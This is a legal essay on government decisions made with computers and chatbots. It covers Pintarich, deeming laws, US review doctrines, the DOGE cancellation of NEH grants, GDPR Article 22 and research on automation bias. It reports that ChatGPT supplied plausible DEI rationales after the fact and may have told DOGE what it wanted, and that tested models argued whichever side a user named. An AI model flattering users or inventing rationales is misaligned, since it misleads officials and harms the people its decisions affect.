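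Kerr's test is better for accountability, because under the majority's test the proof that a decision exists is in an officer's head and an agency's files, while the citizen has only the letter. The majority did have a serious reason for its view. The statute allowed the office to cancel this interest only if it was satisfied of certain things, such as that cancelling would be fair, and nobody had been satisfied of any of them. The public should not lose money because a template was badly worded. Australian law sometimes lets an agency treat a seriously flawed decision as void and decide again. That middle course would have protected the money but required the agency to justify withdrawing what it had sent. Kerr noted that the Deputy Commissioner had chosen not to argue for it.

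A person who receives such a letter today cannot safely rely on it when borrowing money. The Australian Lawyers Alliance's *Computer generated letters and the law* (2019) goes further and treats machine-generated letters as unreliable in themselves, which overstates the ruling. If Celantano had decided to cancel the interest and then used the same template, the letter would have recorded a real decision, but the recipient could not have told the two letters apart. The best protection is to ask a named officer to confirm in writing that she has considered the request and to state what she concluded. Reading any later statements of account also helps. Before Pintarich paid, the office had sent him three that showed interest still growing, and it counted them against him.

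On appeal, Pintarich's lawyers also tried to argue that the letter formed a contract, or that the office could not go back on a promise he had relied on. The court refused to consider these arguments because the office might have called different evidence if they had been raised at trial. Someone who raised them from the start might do better. A senior tax officer called the office's refusal to cancel the interest "a bad look", and a journal article used the phrase in its title, *‘It is a bad look’*.

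### Laws that let a computer decide

A legislature can avoid asking what went on in an official's mind by making the computer's output count as the official's decision. Australia does this with deeming provisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for departments that need new legislation, requires express authority in the statute before a system may make a decision under it. A deeming provision typically lets an official arrange for a program to make certain decisions, then treats each output as that official's decision. It may also let the official replace the output with her own decision. According to the Office, drafters attribute the decision to the person who has the power and responsibility under the scheme.

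The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counted 46 instances where Australian primary legislation authorises automated decision-making. Some provisions only authorise the software, while others, mostly recent, also include safeguards.

A deeming provision establishes who must answer for a decision, but it does not help that person explain it. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, distinguishes between identifying who is responsible for an action and understanding the reasons for it, both of which overseers need. The official deemed to have made the decision may never have seen the case, so a useful provision would also require the agency to keep the inputs, the version of the program and the rule it applied.

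A standard deeming provision would not have helped Pintarich either, because nobody had arranged for the tax office's template to decide about interest, only to print letters. He needed a rule that bound the office to a letter sent by an authorised officer unless the recipient had reason to know it was wrong.

Pressure for reform in Australia comes from Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly claimed welfare debts from about half a million people. In July 2023 a royal commission found it unlawful and called for a general legal framework for automated decisions. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 it assigned the Attorney-General to lead the reform, iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

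Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, then introduced her own bill on September 7, 2026. It would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still preparing its own safeguards, according to an article on Chaney's website, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

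The Australian government also proposed to automate more decisions through a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support. Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, and Sacher (2026) write that the bill would allow automated decisions with "so few safeguards". Barlow reports in *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns* that the bill would extend automation to decisions involving discretion and evaluative judgement, and is believed to be the first in Australia to do so.

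Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, while a margin of assessment is room to judge whether a vague condition is met.

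Suppose a German city received the café's application. If tables had to leave two metres clear, a program could refuse the application, provided a legal provision authorised it to. A person would have to decide if the rule were that tables must not "unduly" obstruct the pavement and the city had a margin of judgement in applying that word, or if the city "may" grant exceptions in hard cases. Pintarich's request also depended on what was fair and reasonable, so it would be poorly suited to full automation under a rule like Germany's.

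Section 35a has two large gaps. Taxes and social benefits fall under separate codes with their own rules on automation, so it doesn't cover much of the German state's high-volume decision-making. It also covers only fully automated decisions, as does the general limit in European data protection law. An official who pastes a chatbot's answer into a refusal and signs it has not, at least formally, issued a fully automated decision.

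Still, the German line is a better default than a deeming provision without limits. If a city wants software to handle discretionary cases, it can often replace the discretion with a rule, such as a fixed width, that the council can debate and a court can read. If a deeming provision covers discretionary decisions, the choice about what matters can end up inside the program without anyone having voted on it.

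### When following advice becomes delegation

Where no statute lets the computer decide, whether a decision is lawful depends on whether the official took advice from the computer or let it decide for her. Suppose the permit officer handles 200 requests a year for exceptions from cafés in financial trouble, and the law leaves each decision to her. She asks a chatbot for a recommendation on each request, and an auditor later counts how often she followed it.

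| Recommendations followed | She may have decided if | The chatbot may have decided if |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (120 of 200) | She weighed every recommendation and rejected the weak ones | She signed 120 unread and worked only on the other 80 |
| 95% (190 of 200) | Most cases were clear and the chatbot was good at them | She looked only at the ten cafés whose owners telephoned |
| 100% (all 200) | She studied each file and came to agree | She never opened a file |

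The law applies to each decision separately. An owner whose refusal was among the 120 unread ones gains nothing from the care the officer took over the other 80. An officer who follows the chatbot 60% of the time can therefore have delegated more decisions than one who always follows it after considering each case.

High agreement can also arise without any influence. Suppose for the moment that every case has a right answer, that the officer and the chatbot each find it 98% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

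0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 ≈ 0.96

The official would agree with the chatbot in 96% of cases without ever reading its output. If each were right only 80% of the time, they would agree in 68%. The agreement rate depends as much on the chatbot and the difficulty of the cases as on the official.

An agency can act lawfully even if it accepts every recommendation it receives. Stephenson (2021), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, suggests that the FCC's scheme might have survived if the states had sent it recommendations instead of making decisions. The FCC could have accepted "most or all" of them, because it would have made an explicit decision each time, which the parties could challenge. Stephenson, who clerked for the judge who wrote the ruling, concedes that the ruling gives little guidance on how to tell an agency that takes advice from one that approves whatever it is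 sent.

An unbroken run of agreement becomes suspicious if the chatbot is known to make mistakes. Suppose 5% of its recommendations are plainly wrong and an attentive officer would catch half of them. She would overrule it in 2.5% of cases. The chance that she would never do so is about 60% over 20 cases (0.975 to the power of 20) but only about 0.6% over 200. An auditor who finds 200 agreements in a row should look further, though the run doesn't prove anything about any one café. The calculation also works only for mistakes that everyone would recognise, such as a recommendation based on the wrong address. There is often no agreed answer about whether a struggling café deserves an exception, so the auditor can't count mistakes in the same way.

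A better test is whether the officer considered this applicant's case and reached her own conclusion, while free to reach a different one. If she did, even a very persuasive chatbot only advised her, but if its output settled the matter without that step, she delegated the decision, even if she signed it. Similarly, Sales says the official should be able to show that her oversight was meaningful rather than a token gesture, that she had the authority and competence to change the result, and that she considered all the relevant data.

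The official's prompts help show whether she made the decision herself. If she typed "Does this plan leave two metres?", she wanted help with a fact, but if she typed "should I grant this?", she was asking the chatbot to decide. The decision can still be hers if she then works through the answer, so the auditor also needs the file system's record of when she opened the application and for how long. A note of her own view from before she consulted the chatbot would be strong evidence in her favour, as would reasons that mention something about the café that the chatbot's output left out.

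The office's instructions can matter more than anything she did. If her manager requires a supervisor's approval for every departure from the chatbot, or allows two minutes per file, she may have had no real freedom to disagree. A policy of always following the chatbot would repeat the housing minister's mistake in *Lavender* and break the related rule against fettering. That rule requires an official with discretion to stay willing to consider an exceptional case. Sales suggests that it may confine AI to supporting roles in discretionary decisions, such as flagging cases for a person to examine. He also accepts that consistency has value, so an officer who gives the chatbot's past recommendations some weight for the sake of equal treatment does nothing wrong.

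The agency holds nearly all of this evidence, so it should have to produce it. In *Pintarich*, an officer's testimony that he had reached no conclusion helped his employer. Such testimony ought also to help a café owner who was refused without anyone considering the decision. But she would usually win only a new decision, and unless the office had changed its procedure, the same officer could ask the chatbot the same question again.

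## Reasons and court review when a chatbot supplied the rationale

A café owner who is refused permission to put tables on the pavement may suspect that nobody considered her application, but she can rarely prove it. A court that reviews the refusal works mostly from the refusal letter and the file behind it. Judges normally check whether the city's reasons are lawful and fit the evidence, rather than deciding for themselves whether to allow the tables. A chatbot can write plausible reasons for almost any decision in seconds, so the court may be reviewing reasons that no official ever had.

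### What courts ask of an agency's reasons

US federal courts review agencies' reasons under rules that the Supreme Court set decades before chatbots existed. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganisation, because it believed that earlier court rulings on trustees required this. The Supreme Court read those rulings differently and refused to consider the other grounds that the commission's lawyers offered for the order. Congress had given the choice to the commission, so the Court could uphold the order only for the reasons the commission itself had given. Lawyers call reasons supplied afterwards "post hoc rationalisations". The managers won, but the commission then reached the same result for reasons of its own, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

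*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) sets the standard for an agency's reasons. The Reagan administration had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could detach. The Court held that even if this was a good reason to give up on the belts, the agency had never explained why it did not require airbags instead. An agency must examine the relevant data, consider the important aspects of the problem and connect the facts to its choice. If it doesn't, a court can set the decision aside as "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general federal law on agency decisions.

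The *Morgan* cases arose from a long dispute over the Secretary of Agriculture's power to limit what agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that the official who decides must personally consider the evidence, though assistants may sift and summarise it. By the time the dispute returned to the Court in 1941, the agents' lawyers had questioned the Secretary about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The Court said this should never have happened, because nobody may cross-examine a judge about how she reached a verdict and officials deserve the same respect.

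The two *Morgan* rulings therefore impose a duty on officials but remove the obvious way to prove a breach. Courts have since allowed exceptions, and may hear from the officials themselves if there is strong evidence of bad faith or if the agency left no adequate record of its reasons. In 2019 the Supreme Court looked at evidence beyond the agency's own file and rejected as contrived the Commerce Secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census.

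### Reasons that nobody had

Suppose the permit officer refuses the café a permit because its owner once shouted at her. She gives a chatbot the file and asks for reasons that would survive a challenge. Within a minute, it writes a page covering the width of the pavement, whether fewer tables would solve the problem, and why a café across the street got its permit. A court applying a test like *State Farm*'s would look for these points, but the officer weighed none of them.

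The court would catch some inventions on the page, such as a wrong width or a café that does not exist, because the file will contradict them. But it cannot detect a reason that played no part in the decision if that reason is lawful and fits the file. *Chenery* is little help, because it stops the city's lawyers from making up reasons after the owner sues, whereas the officer made hers up before she signed, and the law will treat them as the grounds for her decision.

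Officials have long signed reasons that other people wrote, often people who knew which result the boss wanted, and courts accept this. But a junior lawyer who has to write ten pages defending a refusal must read the file, and she may find that the defence doesn't work and tell her superior. Judges sometimes discover the same problem while drafting a ruling, and say that the opinion "won't write". Drafting with a chatbot provides much less of this check. All six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested would argue for whichever side the user named.

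The order of events is often the best evidence available. If the officer settled on a refusal on Monday and first asked the chatbot about the pavement on Tuesday, the width was probably not her reason. A court can work this out only if it sees the prompts as well as the letter.

### How DOGE cancelled the humanities grants

The best-documented case of a chatbot supplying the reasons for an official decision concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. In April 2025, officials from DOGE, the cost-cutting team, cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), two other scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual grant holders sued. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the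 Humanities* on May 7, 2026. Her 143-page opinion reconstructs how DOGE chose the grants.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) normally awards a grant only after outside experts, its own staff and a council of 26 private citizens have reviewed the application. The chairman then decides, and chairmen have followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time. Adam Wolfson, an official with about twenty years at the agency, could recall it cancelling only a couple of grants, when recipients had broken the terms.

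In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated the grants awarded under President Biden as high, medium or low for DEI, or as "N/A". On March 12, two DOGE officials in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had worked in government or with grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

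Fox then turned to the grants that NEH's staff had marked "N/A". He pasted the short description of each one into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt also told it to "Respond factually in less than 120 characters", starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read any of the applications.

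An answer of 120 characters is about twenty words long, which is too short to weigh anything in. A language model also writes from left to right. Unless the version Fox used first worked through the question in a hidden step, it produced "Yes" before any of the explanation, so Fox was in effect asking for a post hoc rationalisation of every answer.

| Project | Part of ChatGPT's explanation for "Yes" |
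|---|---|
| Digitising radio recordings of Boston Pops concerts, 1958–1979 | "sharing valuable cultural heritage" |
| Restoring the oldest building in Albany, from the Dutch colonial period | "preserving and celebrating the historic architecture" |
| Publishing all the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | "impacting waste management and infrastructure codes" |

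The answer about plastics ran to nearly 180 characters, so it did not even follow the instruction on length.

McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated questions that DOGE wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and supplied them. That is possible, since chatbots tend to agree with their users, but the wording of the prompt alone explains a good deal. It asked about any connection "at all" with diversity, equity or inclusion, and nearly all humanities projects have some connection if those terms are undefined.

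Other answers followed a pattern. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans and "No" for one in which veterans and other residents of West Texas would read war literature. Its stated reason for the "No" was that the project "focuses on veterans".

Fox copied the explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff's ratings. The lists went to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and he later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end. He could still see that some of the rationales made no sense. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant whose rationale showed no DEI component, but he conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE had listed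 about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived.

The grant holders never received the rationales. DOGE wrote a form letter, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent it from addresses outside the agency. In one version, DOGE told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities, failed to comply with their terms and were "subject to termination due to several reasonable causes". That version cited the president's agenda and did not mention DEI. A historian of Roman law who received it could not have known that she needed to explain why her subject was not DEI.

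### The three grounds of the ruling

One of McMahon's three independent grounds for striking down the cancellations was that DOGE had no legal authority to make them, because Congress gave the power over NEH's grants to its chairman, not to DOGE. She called McDonald's name on the letters "a fig leaf". McDonald claimed in his deposition that he had made the final decisions, but his own email contradicted him, and he could not explain why some grants were cancelled and others were not.

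The cancellations also violated the First Amendment. When the government pays private people to express their own ideas, it may not withdraw the money because it dislikes their viewpoint. DOGE ended 1,057 grants because it thought they related to DEI. It ended others because they dated from the Biden administration, and McMahon treated those cancellations as punishment for a perceived political association.

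The third ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by the government. For hundreds of projects, ChatGPT's rationale showed that it had answered "Yes" solely because the project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected trait. Fox endorsed this reasoning under oath when he said that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, counted as DEI because it was "focused on a singular race".

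The government would have lost on each of these grounds even with a more accurate chatbot. A more accurate one would not have flagged the Boston Pops, but it would still have flagged the Colfax documentary, and cancelling that grant because of its subject was unconstitutional however accurate the classification. The chatbot's mistakes mattered mainly as evidence that nobody had checked its answers.

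### The government's defence

The government argued that it need not pay for every kind of speech, and that a newly elected administration may change what it funds. Supreme Court rulings support both points, within limits. In 1991 the Court let the government exclude abortion counselling from the family-planning projects it funded. McMahon answered that Congress had written that exclusion into the law, but had told NEH to support work on the country's diversity, including minority and tribal cultures. She accepted that a new administration may set different priorities for future grants, within the statute and the Constitution.

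On discrimination, the government denied that it had classified grants by protected traits. It said the cancellations served merit, equal treatment and thrift, which would be enough under the lenient test that courts apply to ordinary policy choices. McMahon applied stricter tests because the traits included race and religion. She found that the cancellations failed even the lenient test, since DOGE had not compared anyone's merit and a project is not wasteful just because it is about Black history.

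The government also suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, so "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". Neither Fox nor the government could name one case in which he had disagreed with a rationale and spared the grant. McMahon added that lawyers who file briefs with citations invented by AI do not escape punishment by blaming the software.

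Her reasoning on this point will probably be useful in later cases, because it does not depend on anything specific to DOGE. An agency that bases an official act on a chatbot's output is responsible for that output as its own. The case would be harder if an official had read each answer, rejected many and written their own reasons for the rest. A court could not so easily attribute the chatbot's rationale to that official, and would have to look at what the official actually relied on.

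McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices and permanently barred it from enforcing them, but she did not order it to pay anyone. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), dated June 30, reports that NEH had begun restoring the grants. It mentions no appeal, though the government still had a few days left to file one.

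In 2025 McMahon had dismissed the plaintiffs' claims about closed programmes and lost staff. ACLS filed its own appeal on August 1 of that year, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, and the appeals court refused to speed up the case.

### The claim the court left undecided

McMahon did not decide the plaintiffs' claim that the use of ChatGPT was arbitrary and capricious, although some accounts say she ruled that it was. The confusion may come from her preliminary ruling in July 2025, when she thought the claim under the Administrative Procedure Act would probably succeed, but only to the extent that it rested on the First Amendment violation. At that time, nobody outside the government knew about the chatbot.

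McMahon did not decide the claim because she may have had no power to hear it. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that at least some challenges under the Act to grant cancellations belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but has no general power to order an agency to undo a decision. The Authors Guild plaintiffs conceded that the orders appeared to rule out their claim. Since the plaintiffs had already won the same relief on other grounds, McMahon chose to wait for the Supreme Court to settle the question.

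It is also unclear whether DOGE counts as an "agency" under the Act. The government has told the Supreme Court that DOGE only gives advice. In a different case, it called DOGE an agency for the purpose of lending staff to other departments, but would not say that the Act applied to DOGE. The judge in that case remarked that DOGE was "not an agency when it is burdensome but an agency when it is convenient".

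This leaves a gap for less dramatic cases. Suppose NEH's own chairman had asked ChatGPT which grants were "poorly budgeted", read nothing else and cancelled those it named. He would have had more authority than DOGE did, and his criterion would not involve viewpoint or race. The best remaining objection would be a *State Farm* claim that nobody had reasoned about the budgets. A scholar who had lost her grant might find no court that could both hear that claim and restore the grant. The claim looks very strong in the real case, since DOGE examined almost none of the relevant data, but no court has yet held that adopting a chatbot's rationale without reading it is enough by itself to make a decision arbitrary.

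### How the evidence came out

*Chenery* and *State Farm* did shape an earlier stage of the case. To review an agency's reasons, a court needs the record the agency had when it made its decision. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which showed who had chosen the grants, by what criteria, or that anyone had used AI. On December 18, 2025, McMahon ruled that these documents could not be the whole record, which includes everything the decision-makers "directly or indirectly considered". She ordered the government to complete the record and let the plaintiffs gather their own evidence.

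The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents, including Fox's spreadsheets. The plaintiffs' lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath in pretrial depositions. The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) announced on March 6 that the plaintiffs had asked for judgment based on this material. Later that month McMahon allowed the plaintiffs to put videos of the depositions back online because the videos showed "public officials acting in their official capacities", according to Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

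Without the documents, the depositions would have been much less useful. McDonald did not know about ChatGPT, so he could not have revealed its use under questioning, and his claim to have made the final decision would have been hard to rebut without his email. The prompt survived because Fox happened to keep the descriptions, the question and the answers together in a spreadsheet with more than 1,100 rows. If he had typed the questions into a chat window and copied out only a list of names, the court might have seen only that list and a form letter.

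Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of their messages were lost. The plaintiffs asked for penalties. McMahon refused because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone deleted them to keep them out of court. That intent is hard to prove, so the rule offers little protection to someone whose only evidence was a lost chat log.

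An ordinary applicant can't count on a similar investigation. These plaintiffs were national organisations with experienced lawyers, and they still needed a year. When an agency produces a tidy file with a well-written memo, the judge will usually read the memo and go no further, and *Morgan* discourages questions about how much of it the official considered. Agencies may also argue that prompts are part of their private deliberations, and the federal appeals court in Washington held in 2019 that deliberative documents need not go into the record.

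Courts could close much of this gap without overruling *Morgan*. That doctrine protects an official's thoughts, but a prompt is a written communication with an outside supplier's system. If an official relied on the answer, the exchange belongs in the record. If the record shows that an officer got her memo by asking a chatbot to "write reasons for refusing", a judge does not need to question her about her thinking.

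### When the reasons are a trade secret

McMahon could quote DOGE's criterion because Fox had typed it in plain English. By contrast, teachers in Houston could not see how their scores were calculated. The school district rated them partly by a statistical estimate of how much each had raised pupils' test scores, and it could dismiss those who rated badly. A private company, SAS, calculated the estimates and kept its formulas and code secret even from the district. The district did not check the results, and it could not readily correct a single mistake because recalculating one teacher's score might change everybody else's.

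In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court considered whether the district's use of secret formulas to score teachers violated their right to due process, meaning a fair procedure before the government takes away something as valuable as a job. The teachers' expert had been unable to reproduce the scores, even with more access than any teacher would have. The judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims but held that the due process claim should go to trial, because a teacher could not show that a score was wrong without the data and formulas. He did not order SAS, the company that produced the scores, to publish anything. He wrote that if a secret formula is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to strike down the policy of using it and leave the secret intact. The district settled later that year and agreed not to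 dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

Because of the settlement, no court ruled that the district had broken the law. The judge's approach to secrecy is still a good one for public bodies. A company may have a fair claim to keep its formula from competitors, but that doesn't give the government a right to dismiss people for reasons it cannot explain. The agency can instead buy a system it can explain, or keep this one out of decisions that require reasons.

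The European Union's Court of Justice dealt with the same conflict on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, argued that its logic was a trade secret.

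The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not use it. The company might meet the requirement by telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's rights case by case. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority.

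The right covers public authorities as well as companies, but only for automated decisions. In 2023 the Court held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. A person refused a permit or a benefit could argue that the right applies even though an official signed the refusal, because the official drew just as strongly on the chatbot. No ruling has settled whether the Court's reasoning about scores extends to written recommendations.

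Even a chatbot's supplier usually can't explain a particular answer, so an agency that uses a chatbot would do best to follow the Court's suggestion about different data. If a chatbot recommended refusing the café, the city could resubmit the same file, changing only the width of pavement the tables leave clear, and count the refusals. Because the answers vary by chance, it would need to test each width many times. Suppose the chatbot recommends refusal in 90 runs out of 100 when the width is 1.9 metres and in 20 out of 100 when it is 2.1. Then the width made a large difference, and the explanation in the city's letter is at least consistent with how the system behaves. If the figures are 90 and 88, the recommendation hardly depended on the width, whatever reason the city gave in its letter. The city can run this test only while the supplier still offers the same version of the model, so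 it should run it before it starts sending refusals.

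## Human review as a safeguard

Testing a chatbot on altered files can show a city how the system tends to behave, but someone still has to notice when it wrongly recommends refusing a café's application. Most governments give that job to an official who reads each recommendation and approves or changes it. They expect her to catch errors, such as a wrong pavement width, to use judgement where the rules allow it, and to answer for the result so that the public has a person to question.

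An officer who reviews decisions can catch errors, exercise judgement and answer for the outcome, but she can do one of these without the others. If she signs 200 refusals without opening a file, she has caught no errors and exercised no judgement, but her name is on every letter and she may take the blame for mistakes she had little chance of finding.

### What the law accepts as human involvement

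Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A public authority will usually need to rely on the last exception.

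The word "solely" is important because an agency could try to avoid the article by having a person approve each result. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes guidance meant to prevent this. European data protection authorities want oversight that is more than "just a token gesture", and Britain's regulator warns that a decision stays within Article 22 if a human has merely "rubberstamped" it. None of the policies Green read defines meaningful oversight precisely. Between them, they call for a reviewer who has the power to change the result, considers all the relevant data, and understands how the system works. The first two requirements are much the same as those of Sales, the UK judge.

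The *SCHUFA* ruling closed another loophole in the article by holding that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The credit agency had argued that it only calculated scores and left the decisions to lenders, but the German court that referred the case noted that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. Without the ruling, the agency would not have had to explain the score to a refused applicant, and the lender, which did have to give her an explanation, lacked the information to do so.

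A public body that buys or builds a scoring system therefore cannot rely on a caseworker's final review if she nearly always follows the score. The Court of Justice did not set a threshold for "strongly", and a high agreement rate does not establish whether the caseworker or the system made the decision, as with the permit officer's 200 cases.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (automated assessment of a person's characteristics). A minister can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act also loosens earlier restrictions, so organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health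 records. They must inform the person, let her put her case and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if she asks.

The protections in both laws apply only to automated decisions, so a person loses them once an agency can show that an official was meaningfully involved. Green argues that restrictions like Article 22 may therefore encourage agencies to add superficial reviewers. It would be safer to give people an explanation and a second review of any serious decision that relied on a machine, whether or not an official signed it.

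### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require meaningful human input. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms well, but he argues that most of the evidence suggests they can't.

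Human reviewers can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. They can also overlook problems when the machine raises no alert. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Officials who overrule algorithms often choose the wrong cases. Judges in several US jurisdictions have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

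Green also concludes from this that oversight rules make matters worse by giving agencies and suppliers cover for using faulty systems. He would require an agency, before adopting a system, to justify it publicly with evidence that the planned form of review works, and to win approval through a democratic process.

His second conclusion is easier to accept than the full strength of his first. A judge who detains someone against a risk tool's advice may be making an error, but may also be less willing to accept risk than the tool's designers, which is a disagreement about values. The racial disparity is harder to excuse. Green also acknowledges *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The study used a fault that had caused the county's software to show some wrong risk scores.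 Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against the caller's account of the family.

### What experiments have found

The most relevant experiments on officials come from the Netherlands. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked participants to make a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts. Each participant saw a prediction about the teachers, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, and other information that conflicted with it. If people defer more to algorithms than to human experts, participants should have followed the prediction more often when it was attributed to the algorithm.

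Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence that people follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a person's in three studies, with 605 participants, 904 participants and 1,345 civil servants. The second study also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants did this when the prediction counted against a teacher from an ethnic minority, whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm. The civil servants in the third study showed no such pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal may have made them more alert.

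These results are evidence against the idea that civil servants are especially deferential to computers. They do not show that civil servants resist bad advice, because people may follow a mistaken expert and a mistaken algorithm equally often. Participants also made only one decision each, without the fatigue of working through many cases, and the algorithm gave them a score rather than a fluent written argument.

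*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases, with fluently argued recommendations from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other half. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

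The trial was small, and no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. Chatbots also rarely get half of such cases wrong. Still, a permit officer usually has much less training than these doctors and often has less time.

A little knowledge of AI may be a disadvantage. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from a human or an AI. The people who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. Those with some knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The researchers did not assign anyone's level of knowledge, so this is weak evidence about what a training course would do.

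Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. So as models improve, an agency should expect a general reviewer to add less, unless she has information about the case that the system lacks.

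### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% are wrong. Reviewers catch 40% of the errors and wrongly overturn 2% of the sound recommendations. These invented figures show how the parts of a review interact.

- The system makes 50 errors. Reviewers catch 20 of them and miss 30.
- Of the 950 sound recommendations, reviewers overturn 19.
- The office ends up with 30 + 19 = 49 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if nobody had reviewed anything.

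The reviewers made 39 changes, about half of them right, and saved the office a single error. In general, if *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *f* the share of sound recommendations they overturn, the final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review reduces the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. With the figures above, the system has to be wrong more than about 4.8% of the time before review helps.

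Suppose the figures above describe reviewers who have ten minutes per case. Suppose also that with two minutes they catch 20% of errors and overturn 3% of sound recommendations, and with thirty minutes they catch 70% and overturn 1%. The last three columns give the rounded number of wrong decisions that remain.

| Time per case | Staff hours | System wrong 1% of the time | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
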